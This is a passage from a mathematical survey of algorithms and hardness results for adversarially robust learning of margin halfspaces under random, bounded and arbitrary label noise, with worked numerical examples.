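The proof covers radius γ/2, not the full γ of the main theorem, but it extends to (1 − c)γ for any constant c > 0. With (1 − c)γ in place of γ/2 in step 1, the loss exceeds the extended formula by only c(1 − 2λ)(1 − η), so the learner must minimise the loss more accurately, and the number of examples grows like 1/c². Covering 90% of the radius takes 25 times as many examples as covering half. The proof never reaches the full radius because the loss is nearly the same for a score just below γ as for one just above.

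The stated number of examples also looks too small. Montasser and colleagues give it as order 1/(ε²γ²(1 − 2η)²) for ℓ2 shifts, and the version in the conference proceedings has the same formula. Mirror descent needs order (L/ε′)² examples. Their accuracy ε′ is about εγ(1 − 2η)/2, which accounts for the whole stated count. But the slope L is (1 − λ)/γ, which contributes another factor of 1/γ². Recomputing with their parameters gives

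order 1/(ε²γ⁴(1 − 2η)²).

The algorithm still runs in polynomial time, but for γ = 0.1 it needs 100 times as many examples as stated.

Setting λ = η removes the extra factor. The expected loss is then exactly flat for z above γ, so no halfspace can offset errors by having large scores elsewhere. The term (λ − η)(1/γ − 1) in step 3 disappears, and an accuracy of ε′ = ε(1 − 2η)/2 is enough. This is ten times looser in the worked case, 0.015 instead of 0.0015, and the number of examples becomes

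4(1 − η)²/(ε²γ²(1 − 2η)²),

which has the stated order. The lemmas assume η < λ, but their proofs also work for λ = η.

### A second route through generalised linear models

In an appendix, Montasser and colleagues treat the task as fitting a generalised linear model, in which a known function of a linear score gives the expected label. They recode the labels as 0 and 1 and let π(s) equal η for s below −γ, rise linearly to 1 − η at s = γ, and stay constant after that. Since |u·x| is always above γ, the probability that a point x has label 1 is exactly π(u·x).

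If w has a score of at most γ/2 on the correct side, or a score on the wrong side, its predicted probability differs from the true one by at least (1 − 2η)/4. Hence

Pr[z ≤ γ/2] ≤ (16/(1 − 2η)²) · average of (π(w·x) − π(u·x))².

The learner minimises the integral of π(s) − y from s = 0 to s = w·x instead of the squared difference, which is not convex in w. This loss is convex because π never decreases. The average squared difference is at most (1 − 2η)/γ times the amount by which the loss of w exceeds the loss of u, so it is enough to minimise the loss to within εγ(1 − 2η)/16.

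The integral loss is closely related to the two-slope loss with λ = η. For a label of 1, its slope is also −(1 − η) for very low scores and −η for high ones, after scaling by γ, but it changes gradually between −γ and γ instead of jumping at γ. The smoother loss penalises a score of γ/2 less, so the learner has to minimise it more accurately. For ℓ2 shifts and the values in the worked case, the three options compare as follows:

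| Loss | Accuracy ε′ | Largest slope L | Examples, (L/ε′)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slopes, λ = 0.2015 | 0.0015 | 7.99 | 29 million |
| Two slopes, λ = η = 0.2 | 0.015 | 8 | 284,000 |
| Integral of π(s) − y | 0.00019 | 0.8 | 18 million |

These numbers give the required accuracy in expectation. A guarantee that holds with high probability needs somewhat more.

### What an efficient algorithm needs under random errors

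With unlimited computing time, a learner could reach an ordinary error of η + ε from about 1/((1 − 2η)γ²ε) examples. All known efficient algorithms need a number of examples that grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid this.

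They prove it for statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the distribution, to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. Estimating this average from data takes about 1/τ² examples. Many learning methods work this way, including most gradient methods. Kearns showed that any statistical query algorithm for clean labels can be adapted to random label errors.

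For η = 1/3, the 2023 theorem shows that an algorithm of this type needs either more than polynomially many queries in 1/γ or a tolerance that corresponds to roughly 1/(γ^(1/2)ε²) examples. The hard cases are halfspaces that assign +1 to only a fraction ε of a hypercube. Choosing one of them changes any overall average by at most order ε, and detecting this change takes about 1/ε² examples. A learner with unlimited time could instead examine each candidate halfspace's small region separately.

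The lower bound matters only when ε is well below γ^(3/2). Ignoring constants, the bound is about 3 million examples when γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, compared with 100,000 for a learner with unlimited time. At ε = 0.05, with the same γ, it falls below what that learner needs. The bound covers tests based on low-degree polynomials but not every algorithm.

The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, where the best earlier bound was 1/(γ⁴ε²). It draws a batch of examples and repeatedly moves w against the average of

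½((1 − 2η)·sign(w·x) − y)·x.

If w and u classify a point differently, this step moves w towards u by at least (1 − 2η)γ in a suitable sense, because |u·x| is at least γ. If they classify it the same way, the expected step is zero.

These results concern ordinary error and ℓ2 margins. The lower bound also applies to robust learning, since a halfspace's robust risk is never below its ordinary error. The upper bound has a robust counterpart at radius γ/2, because learning with the two-slope loss at λ = η requires the same order of examples.

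Whether an efficient algorithm needs about 1/ε² examples also depends on how common each label is. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm for Gaussian inputs that needs about d/ε + d/max(p, ε)² examples, where p is the probability of the less common label. It also proves a lower bound of order √d/max(p, ε)² for efficient statistical query algorithms. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the algorithm needs about 100,000 examples if the labels are balanced, but 100 million if only one point in a thousand has the less common label. Gaussian inputs have no margin, so this result does not cover robustness.

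### Flip rates that vary from point to point

Annotators make more mistakes on blurred images than on sharp ones, so a single flip rate is often unrealistic. Montasser and colleagues left open the case of bounded errors, where the flip rate η(x) can vary with the point x but is at most η.

Lowering some flip rates gives the learner more accurate labels but unbalances the two-slope loss. At a point with η(x) < λ, correct labels affect w more on average than flipped labels do, even when the score is already above γ. Large scores at clean points can lower the total loss enough to outweigh errors elsewhere, so the learner may choose a w that makes those errors.

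For example, let γ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, and let all true labels be +1. Half the examples lie at (0.1, 0.9), where labels never flip, and half at (0.1, −0.1), where they flip with probability 0.2. The vector w = (1, 0) gives both points a margin of 0.1, and its average loss with λ = 0.2 is 0.16. The minimiser over the unit ball is w ≈ (0.46, 0.89), with a loss of −0.24. Its score is 0.85 at the clean point but −0.04 at the other, so it mislabels half the data. Its error on the noisy labels is 40%, twice the noise bound η.

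No other λ solves this in general. A λ low enough for clean points brings back the hinge loss's problem at noisy points, and the learner is not told which points are noisy.

#### Dividing by the distance to the hyperplane

Two papers found essentially the same solution independently: Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, and Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*. They start from the two-slope loss with its kink at zero, which one can write as

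(1 if w mislabels the example, otherwise 0, minus η) · |w·x|.

The factor |w·x| gives distant points too much influence. Dividing by it would leave the plain error rate minus η, which is what the learner wants to minimise but is not convex. Diakonikolas and Zarifis therefore divide by the distance under the current weights and treat it as a constant during the step. This gives a new convex loss at every step and the update

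w ← w + κ · (y − (1 − 2η)·sign(w·x)) · x / max(|w·x|, γ/2),

where κ is the step size. If w leaves the unit ball, the algorithm rescales it to length 1. The maximum in the denominator prevents huge steps for points very close to the hyperplane.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their version the Perspectron. It divides by |w·x| + γ instead and otherwise uses the same update.

At w = (0.46, 0.89) in the example above, the coefficient on the mislabelled point is now 51 times that on the clean point. With the two-slope loss it was 2.4 times as large, too little to correct the error.

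#### Why the update works

Let M be the denominator, and let err(x) be the probability that w mislabels an example at x. The key inequality states that, averaged over the label, the vector multiplying κ has an inner product with u − w of at least 2(err(x) − η). There are two cases:

- **w and u agree at x.** Then err(x) = η(x), and the inner product is 2(η − η(x))(|u·x| − |w·x|)/M. Since |w·x| is at most M, this is at least −2(η − η(x)), which equals 2(err(x) − η).
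- **w and u disagree at x.** Then err(x) = 1 − η(x), and the inner product is 2(1 − η − η(x))(|u·x| + |w·x|)/M. The sum |u·x| + |w·x| is at least M because |u·x| is at least γ, so the inner product is at least 2(err(x) − η).

The true flip rate η(x) does not appear in the final bound, so the learner needs to know only the ceiling. An overestimate of the ceiling also works. If the learner uses 0.25 when the true ceiling is 0.2, the assumption still holds, but the target rises to 0.25 + ε.

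While the error of w exceeds η + ε, each step therefore lowers the squared distance to u by at least 4κε on average, minus κ² times the squared length of the added vector. The added vector has length at most 4/γ. Starting from w = 0 with κ = γ²ε/8, the iterates have an average error of at most η + ε after 4/(γ²ε²) steps, or 160,000 steps for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The learner then keeps the iterate with the lowest error on fresh examples.

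Diakonikolas and Zarifis use a test set of order 1/ε examples for this choice, ignoring logarithmic factors. This seems too small when the best halfspace has an error well below η, because distinguishing an error of η + ε from one of η + 2ε generally takes order 1/ε² examples. Using 1/ε² test examples keeps the total number of examples at order 1/(γ²ε²), but the slower comparison raises the running time to about d/(γ²ε⁴), the time Chandrasekaran and colleagues state for the Perspectron.

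#### What the bounds improve and what they leave out

For decades, no one knew whether an efficient algorithm could handle bounded errors. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found the first one in 2019, an improper algorithm that needed about 1/(γ³ε⁵) examples. In 2020, Chen, Koehler, Moitra and Yau gave a proper one that needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³). Ignoring constants, these bounds come to 3.2 billion and 80 million examples for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, compared with 40,000 for the 2025 algorithms. The older methods estimated the loss within regions that might contain only a fraction ε of the data, so they had to discard most examples. Random errors are a special case of bounded errors, so the lower bound of 1/ε² for efficient statistical query algorithms applies here too.

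Chandrasekaran and colleagues also extend their method to ceilings on the flip rate that fall as |u·x| grows, so that labels far from the true hyperplane are more reliable. If the formula for the ceiling is known, about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples are enough. They leave open whether the additional factor of 1/ε² is necessary.

Both papers reach error η + ε rather than OPT + ε. Earlier lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general. When many labels are reliable, OPT can be well below η, so the guarantee is much weaker than it looks. In the two-point example, OPT is 0.1, and a classifier with error η + 0.05 = 0.25 may disagree with the true label on up to (0.25 − 0.1)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 25% of points. If every label flipped with probability 0.2, the same error would limit disagreement to 8.3%.

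### From unmoved points to robust risk

The guarantees of both 2025 papers cover only unshifted test points, and a halfspace can satisfy them without being robust. Suppose γ = 0.1, all true labels are +1, and half the data lie at (0.1, 0.5) and half at (0.1, −0.5). The halfspace w = (1, 0) has a margin of 0.1 at both points. The halfspace w = (0.982, 0.189) also labels both points correctly, so it has the lowest possible ordinary error. But its margin at the second point is only 0.004, so its robust risk at radius 0.05 is at least one half.

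The update does not reliably correct this. If labels flip at exactly the maximum rate, a correctly labelled point contributes nothing to the update on average, no matter how close it is to the hyperplane.

A small change to the algorithm gives a robust guarantee for ℓ2 shifts at any radius ρ below γ. The learner keeps the update of Diakonikolas and Zarifis for points with |w·x| > ρ. For points with |w·x| ≤ ρ, it takes a Perceptron step instead:

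w ← w + κk·yx, with k = 2(1 − η)/((1 − 2η)(γ − ρ)).

The proof needs the key inequality with the robust error at radius ρ in place of err(x):

- If |w·x| > ρ and w has length at most 1, no shift of length ρ changes the label that w gives to x. The robust error equals the ordinary error, and the old inequality applies.
- If |w·x| ≤ ρ, count the robust error as 1. The true label times u·x is at least γ, while the true label times w·x is at most ρ. The inner product of the average step (without κ) with u − w is therefore at least k(1 − 2η)(γ − ρ) = 2(1 − η), as required.

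The rest of the argument is unchanged, so the average robust risk of the iterates falls to η + ε. For ρ = γ/2, the vector multiplying κ has length at most 4(1 − η)/((1 − 2η)γ), and the learner needs

4(1 − η)²/(ε²γ²(1 − 2η)²)

steps with one example each. This is exactly the number that the two-slope loss with λ = η needs under random errors, 284,000 in the worked case. The number grows like 1/(γ − ρ)² as ρ approaches γ, so the full radius again remains out of reach.

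The learner must also choose among the T iterates by comparing their robust error at radius ρ on held-out data. On the order of log(T/δ)/ε² examples are enough for this comparison.

The same change works for other norms because the key inequality involves only the scores w·x and u·x. For ℓp shifts with p ≥ 2, mirror descent can replace the Euclidean steps. The number of examples then grows by the same factors as under random errors, which are 1/(q − 1) for finite p and order log d for ℓ∞ shifts.

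## Arbitrary label errors: what can be achieved and at what cost

A learner that assumes nothing about the labels must expect wrong ones wherever they do the most damage. An annotator may have mislabelled everything in one region, or only the clearest cases. There may be no true halfspace to recover, so the exact goal is to match the best one available:

R_γ(ĥ) ≤ OPT_γ + ε,

with the same radius on both sides. As in the last section, b = 0 unless stated otherwise, every input has ℓp norm at most 1, and w has dual norm at most 1.

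### Why the exact goal is out of reach

The problem is already hard without an adversary. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) cites a series of hardness results, the latest from 2023, for learners that assume nothing about the inputs. These results apply even to weak learning, which requires doing only slightly better than guessing.

The running time also rises steeply with the dimension. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) reports a lower bound by Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova, under which proper learners in d ≥ 4 dimensions need about ε^(−⌈(d+1)/2⌉) steps. For ε = 0.01, that is 10¹⁰ steps in nine dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰ in 99. The bound assumes the k-SUM conjecture, under which finding k numbers that sum to zero in a list of n takes about n^⌈k/2⌉ steps.

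A positive radius does not remove the difficulty. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this for ℓ∞ shifts of size 0.5. If a proper learner could reach α·OPT + ε at the full radius in time polynomial in d/ε, for any constant α, every NP problem would have a fast randomised algorithm. Their proof turns the ordinary problem into a robust one:

1. Start with points x and labels y for which it is hard to find a halfspace with few ordinary errors.
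2. Append one more coordinate to each point and set it to y. If v is the weight on this coordinate, the score times the label becomes y(w·x) + v.
3. Add the point (1, …, 1, 0) with label +1, in so many copies that no good learner can afford to get it wrong.

The copies force the original weights to sum to at least 0.5. The absolute values of all weights sum to at most 1, so v is at most 0.5. A data point can then have a margin of 0.5 only if y(w·x) is at least zero, so w labels x correctly without an adversary. A learner that solves the robust problem therefore also solves the ordinary one.

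The argument fails once the learner has some slack in the radius. At radius 0.45, v can be 0.55, and w may misclassify x as long as y(w·x) is at least −0.1.

Slack in the radius is not enough on its own, however. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* shows this for ℓ2 with a reduction from the k-clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k vertices all joined to each other. Each vertex becomes a coordinate, and the intended w has weight 1/√k on every vertex of the clique. For every pair of vertices without an edge, a data point penalises any w that gives both vertices full weight. The margins are of order 1/√k, so if a proper learner could reach error OPT_γ + ε in time f(1/γ)·poly(d, 1/ε) for some function f, it could be used to find k-cliques in time g(k) times a polynomial in the size of the graph. Most complexity theorists think that is impossible.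 The hardness result holds even if the learner's output doesn't have to be robust.

This is why Diakonikolas and colleagues relax both the radius and the error. With the error factor α written as 1 + δ, their goal is

R_(1−ν)γ(ĥ) ≤ (1 + δ)·OPT_γ + ε.

(From here on, δ is the excess error factor, not the failure probability.)

### Why minimising a convex loss is not enough

Take 100 points on a line, so that x is a single number, and let γ = 0.05:

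| Number of points | x | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.06 | +1 |
| 47 | −0.06 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |

The halfspace w = 1 gives the 94 near points a margin of 0.06 and misclassifies only the six distant ones, so OPT is 6%. But its average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ywx/γ), is 1.26, because each distant point has a loss of 21. The minimiser is w = −0.05, which has an average loss of 0.996 and mislabels all 94 near points. Adding an offset would not help, because the data are symmetric and so the best offset is zero.

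Near w = 0, each distant point pulls w in the wrong direction with strength 1/γ = 20, while each near point pulls it back with strength 0.06/0.05 = 1.2. The six distant points pull with a total strength of 120 and the 94 near points with 112.8, so the net pull is in the wrong direction. With four distant points and 96 near ones, the totals would be 80 and 115.2, and the minimiser would classify every near point correctly.

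This tipping point fits a general guarantee. The best halfspace has zero hinge loss wherever it is robustly correct and a loss of at most 1 + 1/γ elsewhere, so the lowest average loss is at most (1 + 1/γ)·OPT. Any point with a margin of at most γ/2 costs the minimiser at least ½. The robust risk of the minimiser at radius γ/2 is therefore at most

2(1 + 1/γ)·OPT.

For γ = 0.05 the factor is 42. If one label in a thousand is wrong, this gives a usable error bound of 4.2%, but if 6% of labels are wrong, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

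*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) shows that the hinge loss is essentially optimal among convex losses when the minimiser's ordinary error is compared with the best margin error. *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) allows the learner to minimise a convex loss over a richer set of functions, as kernel methods do. Every efficient method of this kind still has an error factor of at least order 1/γ, up to logarithms.

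#### Calibration

Minimising a convex loss can also fail at a single point. A loss is calibrated if, at each x separately, nearly minimising the expected loss also nearly minimises the expected robust error, whatever the probability of each label. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that no convex function φ of the score y(w·x) is calibrated for halfspaces and ℓ2 shifts.

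The proof uses a point whose label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. At score s, the expected loss is ½(φ(s) + φ(−s)), which is convex and symmetric in s and therefore lowest at s = 0. But if |s| is at most γ, the adversary can always cause an error, while a larger |s| limits the robust error to one half. With γ = 0.1, the expected logistic loss is 0.693 at s = 0 and 0.724 at s = 0.5, so the score with the lower loss has twice the robust error.

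The published version of the paper defined calibration incorrectly, but a corrigendum fixed the proof without changing this theorem. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extend the result to ReLU functions and neural networks. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves it for classifiers in general.

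Some non-convex losses are calibrated, such as one from Bao and colleagues that equals 1 for every negative score and 1 − s/2 for scores s between 0 and 1. But calibration is defined one point at a time, while a learner must choose a single w for all points. On the 100 points above, this loss averages 0.972 for w = 1 and 0.970 for w = −1, so it is also lower for the halfspace that mislabels 94 of them. The corrigendum withdraws the earlier claim that calibration is sufficient for learning. It also shows that a convex loss can be calibrated if the label errors are bounded, a condition that excludes coin-flip labels.

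Minimizing a capped loss that falls more steeply would select the right classifier here, but such a loss isn't convex, and gradient descent can get stuck where it is flat.

### Guessing which examples to trust

The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues looks for a short list of training examples that the best halfspace classifies correctly, rather than minimising a loss. If the learner knew all such examples, it could discard the rest and treat the problem as one with clean labels. It cannot try every subset of the data to find them. But on clean data, a Perceptron needs only a limited number of updates, however many examples there are, so a short list of correctly classified examples is enough, and the learner can hope to draw such a list at random.

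The algorithm needs an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and outputs a new w after each. Let γ′ be a radius slightly below γ, and count a mistake whenever w gives the next example a margin of at most γ′. The learner has mistake bound M if it makes at most M mistakes on every sequence for which some halfspace has all margins above γ. The p-norm Perceptron from the clean-label section, run at radius γ′, has

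M ≤ (p − 1)·((1 + γ′)/(γ − γ′))².

Given a training set S, one run of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of examples.
2. Feed the list to the online learner and let w be its output.
3. Let T be the set of all examples in S to which w gives a margin of at most γ′.
4. If T is empty, return w. Otherwise toss a fair coin, and return w if it shows heads.
5. If it shows tails, add a random example from T to the list.
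6. Go back to step 2, for M + 1 rounds in total, and then return the last w.

The complete algorithm repeats such runs many times and keeps the halfspace with the fewest robust errors on S at radius γ′.

#### The chance that one run succeeds

Let w\* be the best halfspace on S. Call an example bad if w\* gives it a margin of at most γ, and good otherwise. A fraction OPT of the examples is bad. Call a halfspace acceptable if its robust error on S at radius γ′ is at most (1 + δ)·OPT.

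1. **If w is not acceptable,** the coin shows tails with probability ½ and the run continues. T has more than 1 + δ times as many elements as there are bad examples, so a random element of T is good with probability at least δ/(1 + δ), which is at least δ/2 for δ ≤ 1. With probability at least δ/4, the run therefore continues with another good example on its list.
2. **If w is acceptable,** the run returns it with probability at least ½, which is more than δ/4.
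3. **Over all M + 1 rounds,** the probability that the run never adds a bad example and never stops at an unacceptable w is therefore at least (δ/4)^(M+1).
4. **Such a run must return an acceptable w.** Otherwise it would end with M + 1 good examples on its list. The online learner would have made a mistake on each of them, although w\* gives them all a margin above γ. This contradicts the mistake bound.

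About 2.3·(4/δ)^(M+1) runs are enough for at least one to succeed with 90% probability.

On the 100 points where the hinge loss failed, the algorithm does far better than this bound. The first w is zero, so T contains every example. The run continues and draws one of the 94 good examples with probability ½ × 0.94, which gives the Perceptron a positive w that is right on all 94. The next coin toss returns this w with probability ½, so one run succeeds with probability at least 23.5%, and at least one of ten runs succeeds with probability at least 93%. For γ′ = 0.045 and δ = 0.1, the mistake bound is M = 43,681, and the proof guarantees a success probability of only 40^(−43,682).

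The proof is pessimistic because it assumes the worst case in every round. If OPT is 5% and the current w has a robust error of 30%, at least five in six elements of T are good. That minimum falls to one in eleven only when the robust error is down to 5.5%.

The coin is also unnecessary, because a run can store every w it produces and keep the best at the end. The run then only has to draw good examples until the first acceptable w appears, which happens with probability at least (δ/(1 + δ))^M. For δ = 0.1, this reduces the factor per round from 40 to 11.

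### Running times

With the training radius γ′ = (1 − ν/2)γ from the section on sample sizes, the mistake bound has order p/(ν²γ²) for finite p and order log d/(ν²γ²) for ℓ∞. Each run takes polynomial time, so the number of runs determines the total:

- **Finite p ≥ 2.** The number of runs is (1/δ)^O(p/(ν²γ²)). For ν = δ = 0.1 and fixed p, the total time is 2^O(1/γ²)·poly(d/ε).
- **ℓ∞.** Here log d is in the exponent, and since a^(log d) = d^(log a), the dimension becomes the base. For ν = δ = 0.1 the total time is d^O(1/γ²)·poly(1/ε).

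With the unspecified constant in the exponent set to 1, the exponential factors for 784 pixels are:

| γ | Finite p: 2^(1/γ²) | ℓ∞: 784^(1/γ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.2 | 3 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷² |

The true constants are much larger. For ℓ2 shifts with γ = 0.5 and ν = δ = 0.1, the Perceptron bound is M = 3,481, and the proof requires more than 10^5,500 runs. The theorem therefore describes how the running time grows but can't be used to estimate actual running times. For fixed p, ν and δ, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in d if γ is at least of order 1/√(log d). For ℓ∞ shifts, the guaranteed running time is polynomial in d only if γ is constant.

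The same algorithm can also remove the error factor, but it takes longer. Setting δ = ε gives a robust risk of at most OPT + 2ε, and for fixed p and ν the running time becomes (1/ε)^O(1/γ²)·poly(d/ε). In 2000, Ben-David and Simon gave a bound of this form for ordinary error with an ℓ2 margin. If the constant in the exponent is 1, the first factor is 10⁵⁰ at γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. The k-clique argument is evidence that 1/γ cannot be removed from the exponent of 1/ε.

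### The earlier ℓ2 algorithm

The 2019 algorithm in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* also relies on guessing, but of directions instead of examples. If the current w has more than (1 + δ)·OPT errors at margin γ/2, then w\* is right on a noticeable share of the points that w gets wrong, and the scores of w\* and w differ by at least γ/2 on each of these. The difference w\* − w must therefore have a large component along the main directions in which the misclassified points spread out. The algorithm computes these directions as eigenvectors, tries a fine grid of possible components, and adds each one to w. The guesses need at most 8/(δγ²) dimensions in total, because every correct guess brings w closer to w\*.

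This takes time 2^Õ(1/(δγ²))·poly(d/ε), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The 2020 algorithm replaces the 1/δ in the exponent with log(1/δ). Ignoring constants, this reduces the exponential factor from 2⁴⁰⁰ to 10⁸ when γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The 2020 algorithm is also much simpler and covers every p from 2 to infinity.

The 2019 paper remains important for its lower bound. If the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis), a proper learner with any constant error factor needs time of about 2^((1/γ)²) for ℓ2 margins. Like the k-clique result, this holds even if the output doesn't have to be robust.

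A larger error factor α makes the problem easier. The same paper gives a second algorithm that runs in time poly(d)·(1/ε)^Õ(1/(αγ)²). For γ = 0.05, accepting α = 10 lowers 1/(αγ)² from 400 to 4. If OPT is 0.5%, the error is then at most 5% + ε, which may be good enough. At α = 1/γ the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and a Perceptron already achieves this factor for ordinary error. The paper also shows, assuming another conjecture about approximation problems, that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of (1/γ)^c for some small unspecified constant c. Under that conjecture, the smallest factor achievable in polynomial time lies between (1/γ)^c and 1/γ.

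### Why ℓ∞ shifts cost more

For finite p, the dimension contributes only a polynomial factor to the running time. For ℓ∞, if the constant in the exponent is 1 and γ is 0.2, doubling the dimension multiplies the time by 2²⁵, about 34 million. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that proper learners cannot avoid this kind of growth. For some constant ν > 0, no proper learner with an error factor of 1.5 runs in time f(1/γ)·d^(o(1/γ²))·poly(1/ε), for any function f.

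The proof assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each involving at most three of n true-or-false variables. Under this hypothesis, it takes time exponential in n even to distinguish formulas that some assignment fully satisfies from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

#### From Label Cover to halfspaces

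Manurangsi showed in 2020 that Label Cover is hard under this hypothesis. An instance has k left vertices and some right vertices, and each right vertex has edges to Δ of the left vertices. The solver gives every left vertex one label from a list. Each edge translates the label of its left vertex into a label for its right vertex, and a right vertex is covered if all Δ translations agree. Trying every labelling takes time n^O(k), where n is the size of the instance. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can do much better, even if it only has to distinguish instances where some labelling covers every right vertex from instances where, under every labelling, hardly any right vertex has two neighbours whose translations agree.

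The reduction creates one coordinate for each pair of a left vertex and a label. A labelling corresponds to the w that has weight 1/k on each of its k chosen pairs and zero elsewhere, so that ‖w‖₁ = 1. The right vertices form groups in which every left vertex has exactly one neighbour. Within one group, add up all weights that translate to the same right vertex and the same right label:

- If the labelling covers every right vertex, the weights pile up in threes, tens or whatever Δ is. The result is a vector with k/Δ entries of size Δ/k.
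- If no two translations agree, every weight stays alone, and the result has k entries of size 1/k.

Both vectors sum to 1, but we can distinguish them by giving each entry an independent random sign before adding. The total is then zero on average, and its typical size is the Euclidean length of the vector. This length is √(Δ/k) for the vector with few large entries and √(1/k) for the one with many small entries.

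For example, let k = 10,000 and Δ = 100. A covering labelling gives a vector with 100 entries of 0.01, and the sum of these entries with random signs reaches 0.1 in about 18% of draws. The other vector has 10,000 entries of 0.0001, and its sum with random signs reaches 0.1 less than once in 10²³ draws.

Each choice of signs defines a data point x, called a sign point, with coordinates ±1 and label +1, and w·x is the signed total. A halfspace built from a covering labelling therefore achieves a margin of order √(Δ/k) on a constant fraction of the sign points, and a halfspace built from a bad labelling almost never does. Further data points force the learner to spread its weights as intended. They have so much more probability than the sign points that failing any one of them exceeds the permitted error.

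Since Δ is a constant, γ is of order 1/√k, so k is of order 1/γ². A learner with running time d^o(1/γ²) would solve Label Cover in time n^o(k), which contradicts the hypothesis.

Earlier reductions used data points that each involved only a few of the intended weights. With weights of size 1/k, such a point has a margin of at most order 1/k. A margin of γ therefore limits k to order 1/γ, and the lower bound would be no better than d^(1/γ).

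#### How far the lower bound reaches

The upper and lower bounds match only in how they grow with 1/γ for a fixed, very small ν. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues asked whether the lower bound would hold for ν = 0.1. The printed proof does not show this, because it sets ν = (0.1/Δ)⁴ with Δ above 150,000, which makes ν about 10⁻²⁵. The constants were not chosen to be tight, but a much faster ℓ∞ learner may still exist for the slack that a user would accept. The question is open even for ν = 1, where the output only needs a low ordinary error.

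The proof also cannot rule out error factors of 2 or more, because even the intended halfspace fails more than half of the sign tests, so no halfspace can fail twice as many. In the hard instances, OPT is far below 1/d, so the theorem does not exclude faster learners for a fixed accuracy such as ε = 0.05.

### Other norms and improper learners

Diakonikolas and colleagues give neither an algorithm nor a lower bound for p below 2, and their method cannot be efficient for ℓ1 shifts. An adversary can present an online learner with the points (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, and give each the label that the learner's current w gets wrong. The learner then makes d mistakes, even though the halfspace whose weights are these labels has an ℓ1 margin of 1 on every point. Every online learner therefore has M ≥ d, so the method's guarantee requires a number of runs exponential in the dimension.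 With random label errors, ℓ1 shifts only multiplied the number of examples by d, because M was not in an exponent.

Improper learners can beat the proper lower bound if only ordinary error matters. In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan reached error OPT_γ + ε for ℓ2 margins in time 2^Õ(1/γ)·poly(d/ε), using convex optimisation over a richer set of functions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponential factor at γ = 0.1 is about 1,000, compared with 10³⁰ for a proper learner. But the number of examples grows exponentially in 1/γ, whereas a proper learner needs only order 1/(ε²γ²). The output may also not be robust to shifted test points, and Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether a robust improper learner can be much faster than a proper one.

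*Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) later extended margin learning to intersections of k halfspaces with arbitrary label errors. Its learner does nearly as well as the best classifier does when the inputs are shifted slightly at random, and any learner for that setting also works for data with a margin. The guarantees are for error on unshifted test points.

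Assumptions about the inputs can narrow the gap between proper and improper learners. For Gaussian inputs and ordinary error, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a proper learner that is nearly as fast as the best improper one.

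## Arbitrary label errors when the inputs are well behaved

The hardness proofs in the last section depend on specially built inputs as well as wrong labels. With the same arbitrary labels, learners can do much better if the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution. The usual example is the standard Gaussian, where the d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Many results also hold for log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. An example is the uniform distribution on a convex body. A distribution is isotropic if it has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. As before, b = 0 unless stated otherwise.

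### How many points lie near the hyperplane

Scale w to Euclidean length 1. An ℓ2 adversary can then change the halfspace's answer at x exactly when |w·x| ≤ γ. Under a standard Gaussian, w·x is a sum of independent Gaussians with total variance Σwⱼ² = 1, so it is a standard Gaussian variable too. Its density never exceeds 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, and the band from −γ to γ has width 2γ. Hence

Pr[|w·x| ≤ γ] ≤ 0.8γ,

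and for small γ the two sides are almost equal. The band contains 8.0% of points at γ = 0.1 and 38.3% at γ = 0.5. For isotropic log-concave inputs, the density of w·x is at most 1 everywhere and at least some constant near zero, so the mass is again proportional to γ and never above 2γ.

These radii are on a different scale from those in the last section, where inputs had norm at most 1. A Gaussian input with 784 coordinates has norm about 28, so γ = 0.1 here corresponds to 0.0036 on the old scale. At that radius, the guessing algorithm's exponential factor 2^(1/γ²) would be about 2^78,000.

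The robust risk of a halfspace is therefore the mass of the band plus the share of mislabelled points outside it.

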